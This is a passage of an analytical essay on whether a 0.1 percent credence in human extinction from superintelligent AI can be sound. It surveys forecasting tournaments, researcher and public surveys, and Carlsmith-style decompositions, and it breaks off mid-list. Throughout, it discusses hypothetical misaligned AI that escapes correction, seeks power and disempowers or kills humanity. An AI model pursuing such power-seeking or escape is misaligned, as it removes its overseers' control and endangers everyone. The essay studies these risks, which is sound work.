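# Can someone reasoning soundly put the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI at 0.1 percent?

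## What does an estimate of 0.1 percent claim, and why is its soundness disputed?

Artificial superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but the leading AI companies are working towards it, and some of their own researchers fear that it could kill everyone. Estimates of this risk vary widely. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reported that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99 percent. Some careful forecasters put the chance of extinction near 0.1 percent, or one in a thousand. Many critics of that low figure hold that nobody who reasons well could arrive at it. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what someone who gives the figure is claiming.

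Each of these figures is a credence, a measure from 0 to 100 percent of how confident a person is that something is true, given what they know. Some other probabilities are frequencies. An insurer, for example, can put a house's yearly chance of fire at 0.1 percent by counting houses and fires. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because it has never happened. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species* that it would take events that have been either very improbable historically or entirely without precedent, which brings deep uncertainty.

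Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent thinks extinction is about as likely as ten heads in a row from a fair coin (1 in 1,024), and should regard odds of 999 to 1 against it as fair. If she is well calibrated, about one in every thousand claims to which she gives this probability will turn out to be true. She is not claiming that the risk is too small to bother with. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

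The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes subjective probability as requiring only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. By that test alone, neither 0.1 percent nor 99.99 percent is unsound. Anyone who calls either figure unsound must therefore think that evidence constrains belief more tightly than consistency does, and theories of rational belief differ over how much more tightly.

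### The event, the deadline and the condition

People who work on AI usually call these estimates p(doom), an informal term for how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is. According to the encyclopedia article *P(doom)*, the term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in clear thinking and the risks of AI. It became prominent in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4.

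The general public met the idea much more abruptly, in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team working on how to make AI systems follow human goals, publicly backed him. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Hubinger: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He considered the risk from existing models low, but said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

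Hubinger's figure is at least a hundred times the very low estimate. It is also unusually clear, because it specifies an event (the death of all humans) and a deadline. Most statements of p(doom) are vaguer. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Marcus, in *p(doom)*, takes the term to mean extinction within perhaps a hundred years. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction*, criticises the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and asks which outcomes are similarly bad. The question is fair, because a probability cannot be too high or too low if the event is undefined.

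Extinction, disempowerment and a catastrophe that humanity recovers from are different events. Extinction is the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot recover. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, which people might survive, perhaps even comfortably. An AI-assisted plague or war might instead kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to rebuild. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguished between such outcomes in a remark that Axios quotes. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano expects them to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens "then most people could die". He expects the loss of control but describes the deaths only as a possibility, and refers to most people rather than everyone.

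The same person can therefore give very different numbers without changing their mind, if the numbers cover different events or periods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two statements by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI. In one, Hinton called 10 percent a reasonable figure for AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he put "the existential threat" at more than 50 percent. The wording leaves unclear whether the statements contradict each other or the second covers a wider event and has no deadline.

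Besides the event and the deadline there is the condition. Bensinger and colleagues, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a body that campaigns against building superintelligence, hold that extinction is the expected outcome *if* researchers build it with anything like present methods. That is a claim about what follows from building it. An overall estimate also has to count the futures in which nobody does. The two are related by a simple product:

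P(extinction by a date) = P(superintelligence by that date) × P(extinction by that date, given superintelligence by that date)

The table applies this to an imaginary forecaster with one fixed set of beliefs, using only invented numbers. Disempowerment includes extinction, because humans would lose all control if they went extinct.

| Deadline | Someone builds superintelligence | Extinction, if someone builds it | Extinction, overall | Disempowerment, if someone builds it | Disempowerment, overall |
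|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 4% | 2% |
| 2100 | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 10% | 8% |

Her answers span a thousandfold range, from 0.01 to 10 percent, and 0.1 percent appears three times with a different meaning each time. If a newspaper printed her lowest and highest answers side by side, readers would think they came from two people who disagreed sharply.

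The sooner someone expects superintelligence, the less it matters whether their estimate assumes it will be built. *My p(doom) is 2.76%* gives an 85 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at all significant cognitive tasks will arrive by 2040. If the 2.76 percent already allows for the chance that it won't, the figure assuming arrival is about 3.2 percent, which is only slightly higher. But someone else might think superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone by then if it does. Her overall figure for 2030 is 0.1 percent, even though she fears superintelligence as much as many people who would call her complacent. An estimate of 0.1 percent is therefore a much bolder claim when it covers the whole century, or assumes that superintelligence is built, than when it covers only the next few years and allows for the chance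 that it isn't.

### The dispute in its plainest form

Even when the event, the deadline and the condition are all clear, people dispute whether a credence of 0.1 percent can be sound. Shminux (2023) put the doubt simply in a question on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* starts from the common view that the study of AI alignment is "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn for a field whose members do not yet share settled foundations. Yet plenty of people in and around this field were confident. Some reasoned, roughly, that there are many ways to die and only one chance to get things right. Others reasoned that AI is one more disruptive invention, and that earlier ones had all turned out well on balance. Shminux could follow both arguments but could not see how either justified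 great confidence without empirical confirmation or sound science. In the discussion that followed, shminux accepted 10, 50 and 90 percent as reasonable answers and thought that anything more confident would go beyond what people understand.

On that view, 0.1 percent is far too extreme. Several replies in the thread *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* dispute that an immature field calls for a moderate probability. One commenter imagined an airliner pilot whose only working control is the throttle. The pilot doesn't know how throttle settings affect the flight path, so he can't predict where the plane will end up. He can still predict that it will come to a stop and that few of the possible stops are good, so he can be confident of a bad outcome without knowing the details. Another commenter asked how anyone knows that the situation resembles an airliner, since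 a ship that nobody can steer just bobs about. I think this exchange undermines the original question more than anything else in the thread, because it shows that ignorance about a process doesn't justify any particular probability, whether high, low or moderate, unless one also says what sort of process it is.

In a different reply, a commenter used Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, under which evidence multiplies the odds of a claim. Moving from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 81, while moving from 0.01 to 1 percent multiplies them by about 101, so the commenter argued that the second move takes more evidence even though it looks tiny. The same calculation applies to lowering an estimate. Someone who starts at 10 percent and wants to reach 0.1 percent needs evidence about 111 times as probable if humanity survives as if it does not, and such evidence is hard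 to find for an unprecedented event. Starting at 0.1 percent requires a good reason but no such evidence. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior, the credence a person holds before weighing the evidence and arguments at issue.

A 2024 LessWrong dialogue, *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, discusses two estimates, 0.12 and 0.4 percent. Both came largely from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. The two figures are not estimates of the same thing, because the 0.4 percent was for extinction, while the 0.12 percent, from a group of sceptics in a Forecasting Research Institute study, was for "existential catastrophe" by 2100.

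One participant, Alex, called such percentages "unseriously low" and doubted that the forecasters were answering the actual question. No forecaster can be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so one who only wants a high score does best to answer zero. Forecasters who ignore rare shocks will also look slightly better than their rivals until a shock occurs. Alex found it suspicious that the superforecasters gave low figures for every kind of extinction, and asked whether they had started from a very low prior or had learned something that lowered their estimates. Alex considered figures between 0.1 and 1 percent to be near the limit of what people can trust their own reasoning to produce, and comparable to the probability one gives to conspiracy theories or to being secretly mentally ill.

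The other participant thought that people should defer to superforecasters quite a lot, though not entirely. This participant argued that the forecasters had probably taken the task seriously, since they were anonymous and had no money at stake. The claim about money is doubtful, because *The Extinction Tournament*, an account of the forecasting tournament behind the 0.4 percent, describes monetary prizes for accuracy. The participant also argued that if the habit of ignoring shocks were strong enough to discredit the forecasters, practice at forecasting would make people worse at long-range questions, which seemed implausible. The low figures for other causes of extinction were supported by evidence too, such as the record of natural pandemics and wars. The participant's main argument was that superforecasters are good at turning vague considerations into calibrated numbers, while most people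 are terrible at it.

Towards the end they discussed research by the group AI Impacts on breaks in technological trends. The defender recalled that in about 35 case studies the group had found one break that extrapolation would have missed, in the power of explosives. The defender remarked that 1 in 35 is not far from 2.13 percent, the superforecasters' average for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. The similarity means little, since a jump in a trend line and the death of 800 million people are different events. But 2.13 percent is about five times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, so they did distinguish between mass death and extinction.

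The two disagreed about whom to trust to turn arguments into numbers. Most of the defence is about the people who gave the figures, and very little of it is about AI. If it is reasonable to defer to good forecasters, a person could soundly hold a very low estimate without a theory of superintelligence, so this focus is not a flaw in the defence.

### Three complaints

Alex raises different kinds of objection, and most arguments about p(doom) contain the same mixture. A critic of 0.1 percent may mean that a fair weighing of the evidence about AI supports a higher number, that the person who gave the estimate reasoned badly, or that no one could reach it by sound reasoning.

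Sound reasoning and a correct estimate don't always go together. Somebody who dismisses the subject because it reminds him of a film, and writes down 0.1 percent, has reasoned badly even if the evidence happens to support that number. A forecaster who works through every argument carefully but lacks one crucial fact may reason well and still be off by a factor of a hundred. One commenter on the 2023 question missed this distinction when he argued that a high estimate is "correct or 'rational'" if most futures in fact lead to extinction. The estimate might then be correct, but whether it is rational depends on the information the person had.

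Alex suspects that superforecasters benefit from ignoring shocks. If so, that discredits those forecasters' reasoning but leaves other people's estimates of 0.1 percent unaffected. Alex's closing position is much broader: the future is so irreducibly uncertain that very low and very high percentages are both unjustified. Only an objection of this kind, that no good reasoning could produce the figure, applies to everyone who holds it. It also applies to Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent, though some people who raise it against the optimists may not welcome that.

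Such a sweeping claim is also easier to refute. A defender needs to show only that there is one sound way to reach 0.1 percent, not that the number is right or that most people who give it have thought hard. A critic has to say how low an estimate must be before it is unsound, and why, and the two LessWrong discussions differ on this. The 2023 question sets the line at about 10 percent because the field is immature. That would rule out even the superforecasters' 2.13 percent for a disaster that most people survive, and the objection would presumably cease to apply once the field matured. Alex sets the line somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percent, for a reason that progress in AI research would not remove. Alex grants that a very low credence can be valid if one's reasoning is good and has missed nothing important, but argues that nobody is entitled to be 99.9 percent sure of that.

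## How many people hold estimates this low, and how much depends on how they are asked?

The best record of very low estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 0.4 percent that Alex found too low to be serious is from this tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear war, or on existential risk in general. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written arguments in teams, and the institute gave prizes for accuracy and for good arguments.

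It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy on whether anyone will be alive in 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the institute used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The closer these predictions were to the others' actual answers, the higher the participants scored.

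Reciprocal scoring partly answers Alex's complaint that a forecaster who wants a high score does best to say zero. Someone who expects the others to say 1 percent should predict 1 percent, and she loses nothing by giving her honest opinion as her own forecast. But the method rewards knowledge of other forecasters, which may not go with knowledge of AI. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting what superforecasters would say; the two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The method covered only dates after 2030, so Alex's complaint still applies to the 2030 figures.

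The institute counted it as extinction if AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. That is a demanding definition. If AI killed 99.99 percent of humanity, some 800,000 people would survive and the answer would still be "no". The participants also forecast a wider catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Neither question covered a future in which people survive but lose control. These were the median answers:

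| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

At least half of the 88 superforecasters who answered put the risk by 2050 at 0.1 percent or lower, since their median was 0.03 percent. Between 8 and 44 of them gave an estimate that low for 2100. The upper limit is half the group, because the median was 0.38 percent. The lower limit comes from the 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people guess what others will say. Their median was 0.088 percent, so at least 8 of them were below 0.1 percent. Among the AI experts, the five best scorers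 had a median of 0.24 percent, against 3 percent for the experts as a whole. In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores tended to be less worried. We don't know whether they were also closer to the truth, because nobody has yet been able to compare reciprocal scores with accuracy over decades.

After the tournament, the institute also surveyed the participants on how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. It defined this as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as deeply. The 78 superforecasters who replied had a median estimate of 0.225 percent for extinction by 2100 without assuming that such AI would arrive by 2070. When they assumed it would, their median was 1 percent for extinction by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. Much of their optimism therefore came from doubt that such AI would arrive by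 2070. Someone who shared their view of the danger but was sure of that arrival date would have to put the risk by 2100 at about 1 percent.

The tournament's participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced much faster than most of them expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the last 18 months of progress the most. People still quote 0.38 percent most often as the superforecasters' view, but that figure dates from 2022, and the same people might not give it today. The institute later brought sceptics and worried experts together in a smaller project, which produced the sceptics' 0.12 percent. It also set up the regular forecasts described below.

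### What the medians hide

A median is the middle answer, and it doesn't show how far away the others are. Suppose five forecasters answer 0, 0.0001, 0.4, 5 and 40 percent. Their median is 0.4 percent and their mean is about 9 percent. Either number fairly summarizes the five answers, but only one forecaster believes anything close to 0.4 percent, and none believes anything close to 9 percent.

In the tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of zero. Seven of the superforecasters and experts answered exactly zero. Some of them may have meant that extinction was impossible, and others may have been rounding down. The difference matters because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, but evidence can raise an estimate of 0.1 percent or even one in a billion.

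Many other superforecasters gave estimates far below 0.1 percent but above zero. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of high estimates, gave 0.00002 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2070 when pressed for a number in 2021. Readers on LessWrong were incredulous, but his estimate would not have put him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for the work behind modern AI, has refused to give an exact figure, but has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. That would put his estimate below about one in a million for this century, which is a thousandth of 0.1 percent.

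Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' answers for 2100 ran fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. An estimate of 0.1 percent, unremarkable among superforecasters, was therefore close to the bottom of the experts' range. Their answers for 2030 varied much more, covering about ten orders of magnitude. That range may exaggerate their disagreement, because two people who both think something will almost certainly not happen by 2030 can easily give probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand, and the difference wouldn't change how either of them lives.

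### Newer figures

The main surveys and forecasts since then concern events broader than extinction. They can still give an upper limit for a person's estimate of extinction risk, because nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than an event that includes it.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 estimates are less than half of what the tournament's AI experts gave for nearly the same event. The two panels consist of different people, so the lower estimates don't show that experts have become less worried.

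The tournament results allow a rough guess at what the LEAP experts would say about extinction. The median for extinction by 2050 was about a fifth of the median for catastrophe among the tournament's AI experts, and about a twenty-fifth among superforecasters. If the LEAP panel's ratio fell in this range, its median for extinction by 2050 would be between 0.08 and 0.44 percent. The same method gives about 1 percent for 2100. Ratios between medians are crude, but they suggest that a very low estimate would not be unusual for 2050, even among experts in 2026, though it would be on the low side for the whole century.

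The Forecasting Research Institute also put this kind of question to AI systems. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median forecast of four leading language models. On 10 September 2026, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, again defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, was 0.01 percent within twelve months, 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. For 2050, the individual models ranged from 1.5 percent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). One reason the institute gives for taking these figures seriously is that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the benchmark can score only questions that have already resolved, so it is weak evidence of how well a model can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

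Surveys of AI researchers give higher numbers, for an even broader event. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its most general question, which sets no deadline, is how likely further progress in AI is to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered it. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. So at least one researcher in twenty made a far more sweeping claim than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, by giving zero, or a number that rounds to it, for an event that includes the loss of human control at any time in the future.

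AI Impacts did not publish the results of the 2024 survey until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. Researchers with very low estimates are therefore in the minority who answered below 10 percent. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the different versions gave similar answers that year, with a median of 5 percent for most and 10 percent for one. The apparent doubling of the median from 2023 to 2024 may be real, but part of it could come from comparing different versions of the question.

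Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and only 2,778 took part. If many sceptics declined for the same reason as Dietterich, the survey misses people who would have given very low estimates. But busy researchers who are mildly worried also ignore surveys, so the low response rate doesn't show whether the survey's estimates are too high or too low, or by how much.

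Estimates can depend heavily on who answers. The organisers of a public event about AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40 and 60 percent before the event, around ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from ranges instead of writing down a number.

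Selection is even stronger among people who work on existential risk for a living. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The lowest answer was 5 percent. The question covered every cause, not only AI. A high answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent expects everyone to die. One put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another thought that full extinction was "fairly hard".

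Kauk gave the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and found far more agreement. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Very low estimates are much rarer among language models than among the researchers who build them, but this is poor evidence against such estimates because the models were trained on text that includes the surveys. Nearly a fifth of their explanations referred to experts, forecasters or polls, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what humans have written. A person who asks a chatbot about the risk may get the impression of a consensus near 10 percent, even though the people whose writing produced that figure disagree widely.

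The table puts these medians side by side. No two groups that differ in both event and deadline can be compared directly.

| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
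| Four language models (AIRO) | September 2026 | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | At least 10% |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Leaders in existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |

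### Percentages and odds

The general public may contain more people with very low estimates than any of these groups, but it is hard to tell because their answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 66 percent of respondents called extinction from AI "not at all likely" within ten years, and 46 percent said the same about the next fifty. In a YouGov poll that year, which set no time limit, 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end the human race. "Not at all likely" could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion, and most people who chose that answer probably had neither figure in mind.

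The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause. When they answered with a percentage, their median estimate was 5 percent, or 1 in 20. When they instead filled in the blank in "1 in X", with examples of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning to guide them, the median was about 1 in 15 million. (Another account of the experiment gives 1 in 30 million.) Either figure is lower than 5 percent by a factor of around a million.

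The format and the examples both changed, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. When asked for a percentage, people who think something will hardly ever happen are likely to give a small whole number, such as 1 or 5. To express 1 in 15 million they would have to write 0.0000067 percent, which few people would do unprompted. The examples show how small probabilities can be, but they may also pull answers down towards the numbers listed. A list of common misfortunes might have pulled them up. There is no reason to treat either answer as what the public really thinks, since many respondents presumably had no settled opinion more precise than "unlikely" before they were asked for a number.

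Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that researchers don't know how to draw out forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

Someone with no practice in forecasting who says 0.1 percent might have said 1 percent or one in a million on a different form, so it would be a mistake to rely much on the exact figure. It neither proves that she is wildly overconfident nor shows that she supports that number after careful thought. Surveys that ask for percentages may also undercount people with very low estimates, because some of them will have written 1 percent and meant "practically never". Superforecasters have much more practice with probabilities, and the format didn't stop them from using decimals,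 since their median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million. Their figures probably depend less on the form, though the public's result doesn't show how much less.

The same problem can affect larger estimates. The public's 5 percent for extinction from any cause matches the AI researchers' median in 2023. Researchers know more about AI than the public does, but that knowledge doesn't teach them to tell 5 percent from 0.5 percent, and some who answered 5 percent may also have meant little more than "unlikely, but not absurd". It is much harder to believe that someone who answered 50 percent had one in a million in mind.

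For that reason the mean of the researchers' answers is more robust than their median. If everyone in the lower half of the 2023 sample, none of whom gave more than 5 percent, had written one in a million instead, the median would have collapsed. The mean would have fallen by at most 2.5 percentage points, from 16.2 to 13.7 percent, because high answers account for most of it. A change of format could therefore lead a large part of the profession to give very low estimates while barely changing their disagreement with their most worried colleagues.

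## What must someone believe to arrive at 0.1 percent?

Two people can both put the risk at 0.1 percent and agree on almost nothing about AI. One might expect superintelligence within ten years and trust researchers to make it safe, while the other thinks nobody will build it this century. To see what each is committed to, it helps to divide the risk into the steps that would lead to extinction:

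1. Someone builds superintelligence before the deadline.
2. The system is misaligned, which means that its goals conflict with human interests.
3. It escapes correction, because people don't notice the problem, or can't fix it or shut the system down.
4. It kills everyone.

The chance of extinction by this route is a product of four probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(misaligned, if built) × P(escapes, if built and misaligned) × P(kills everyone, if all of that has happened)

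Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. To estimate the last one, a forecaster has to assume that people have built a superintelligence, failed to align it and failed to stop it, and then judge how likely it is that nobody survives.

If superintelligence is certain to arrive in time and each of the other three steps has a 10 percent chance, the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent, even though none of those three figures is extreme. To reach the same total, someone who gives superintelligence a 70 percent chance must put the risk of extinction given superintelligence near 1 in 700, or about 11 percent at each later step if the steps are equally likely. The table shows these and other ways to reach 0.1 percent, again with invented numbers.

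| What the person mainly relies on | Built in time | Misaligned | Escapes correction | Kills everyone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good odds at every later step | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Alignment being easy | 70% | 1.5% | 40% | 25% | 0.1% |
| People stepping in | 70% | 40% | 1.5% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Some people surviving a takeover | 70% | 50% | 30% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Superintelligence arriving late | 2% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 0.1% |

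The first person gives no step less than a 10 percent chance, while each of the others gives one step 2 percent or less. The fourth sees a chance of more than 10 percent that a misaligned superintelligence escapes human control, which many people would count as p(doom). The fifth thinks superintelligence would have a 5 percent chance of killing everyone if somebody built it by the deadline. An argument that alignment is hard should greatly worry the second person, but could at most double the fourth person's estimate.

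The first row also requires a bolder opinion than it appears to. Putting the last step at 10 percent means believing that humanity would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction even if nobody could stop a hostile superintelligence.

### When one failure makes the next more likely

The first person's estimate is easy to get wrong, because the three later steps may have a common cause. Suppose she doesn't know how hard advanced AI is to control. She gives nine chances in ten to a mild world, where each of the three steps has a probability of 4 percent, and one chance in ten to a severe world, where each has a probability of 64 percent. Each step still averages 10 percent. But the chance that all three happen is 0.0064 percent in the mild world and about 26 percent in the severe one. The weighted average is about 2.6 percent, 26 times the 0.1 percent she would get by multiplying the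 three averages.

Multiplication still works if she uses the right conditional probabilities. Misalignment is much more common in the severe world, so once it has happened, the chance that she is in that world rises from 10 to 64 percent. The chance that the system escapes correction is then 42 percent, not 10. If it does escape, the chance that she is in the severe world rises to 97 percent, and the chance that the system kills everyone is 62 percent. Multiplying the 10 percent chance of misalignment by 42 percent and 62 percent gives 2.6 percent, as before.

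To bring her total down to 0.1 percent without changing anything else about the two worlds, she would have to give the severe world a chance of about 1 in 280. So a very low estimate requires both doubt about each step and great confidence that no single cause would make them all go wrong together. Very rapid progress could be such a cause, because it would leave researchers less time to align a system and governments less time to react.

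An early failure could instead make later ones less likely, in which case multiplying the averages would overstate the risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks serious accidents would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps even worldwide bans.

### Six premises and twelve reviewers

Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, is the best-known serious attempt at this kind of calculation. He asked how likely it is that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People might survive such an event. He concentrated on systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

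Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied his estimates to get about 5 percent. Twelve reviewers then gave their own estimates, and in 2023 a group of superforecasters did the same. The table shows his estimates, those of four reviewers, and the superforecasters' medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Super-forecasters |
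|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 25% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 15% | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 30% | 20% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
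| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| **Overall** | 5% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

The twelve reviewers' overall figures ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, a factor of nearly four million. Two of the people in the table, Leopold Aschenbrenner (0.5 percent) and Daniel Kokotajlo (65 percent), later worked at OpenAI.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave an estimate about 13 times lower than Carlsmith's, though they differed by less than a factor of three on every premise. Garfinkel was somewhat more optimistic about five of the six premises, and the differences multiplied. The lowest probability he gave any premise was 15 percent. If a quarter of the catastrophes he had in mind would kill everyone, his figures would imply a 0.1 percent risk of extinction. He is a good example of someone who comes close to that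 very low estimate through moderate beliefs.

Thorstad reached his estimate of 0.00002 percent, one of the lowest listed above, very differently. He thought the systems were more likely to become feasible than Carlsmith did, but he gave 0.1 percent to the premise about alignment and 0.5 percent to the one about disempowerment. Those two premises account for most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's, so a critic can concentrate on them. To challenge Garfinkel's estimate, a critic would have to move him a little on several premises at once.

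Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's estimates also depended heavily on timing. Both doubted that the systems would become feasible by 2070, and AI has advanced a great deal since they answered. If we raise the probability of that first premise to 100 percent and keep their other probabilities, Garfinkel's estimate becomes about 1.4 percent and Aschenbrenner's about 2.1 percent. A low estimate that depends on timing can therefore go out of date even if its assumptions about alignment were right.

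Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on his number. Low values for every premise gave him about 1 percent, and high values gave about 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had recently been thinking about, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Even his low result is about ten times higher than 0.1 percent, though it covers more outcomes than extinction.

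### How far 2.6 percent is from 0.1 percent

A more recent calculation comes from a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The blogger named five things that might prevent this and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it had failed:

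- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training, in which developers reward an AI for behaviour they like, makes it safe enough (70 percent).
- Researchers find better methods that work (70 percent).
- The AI tries something alarming before it is strong enough to succeed, and people shut it down (60 percent).
- The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone (20 percent).

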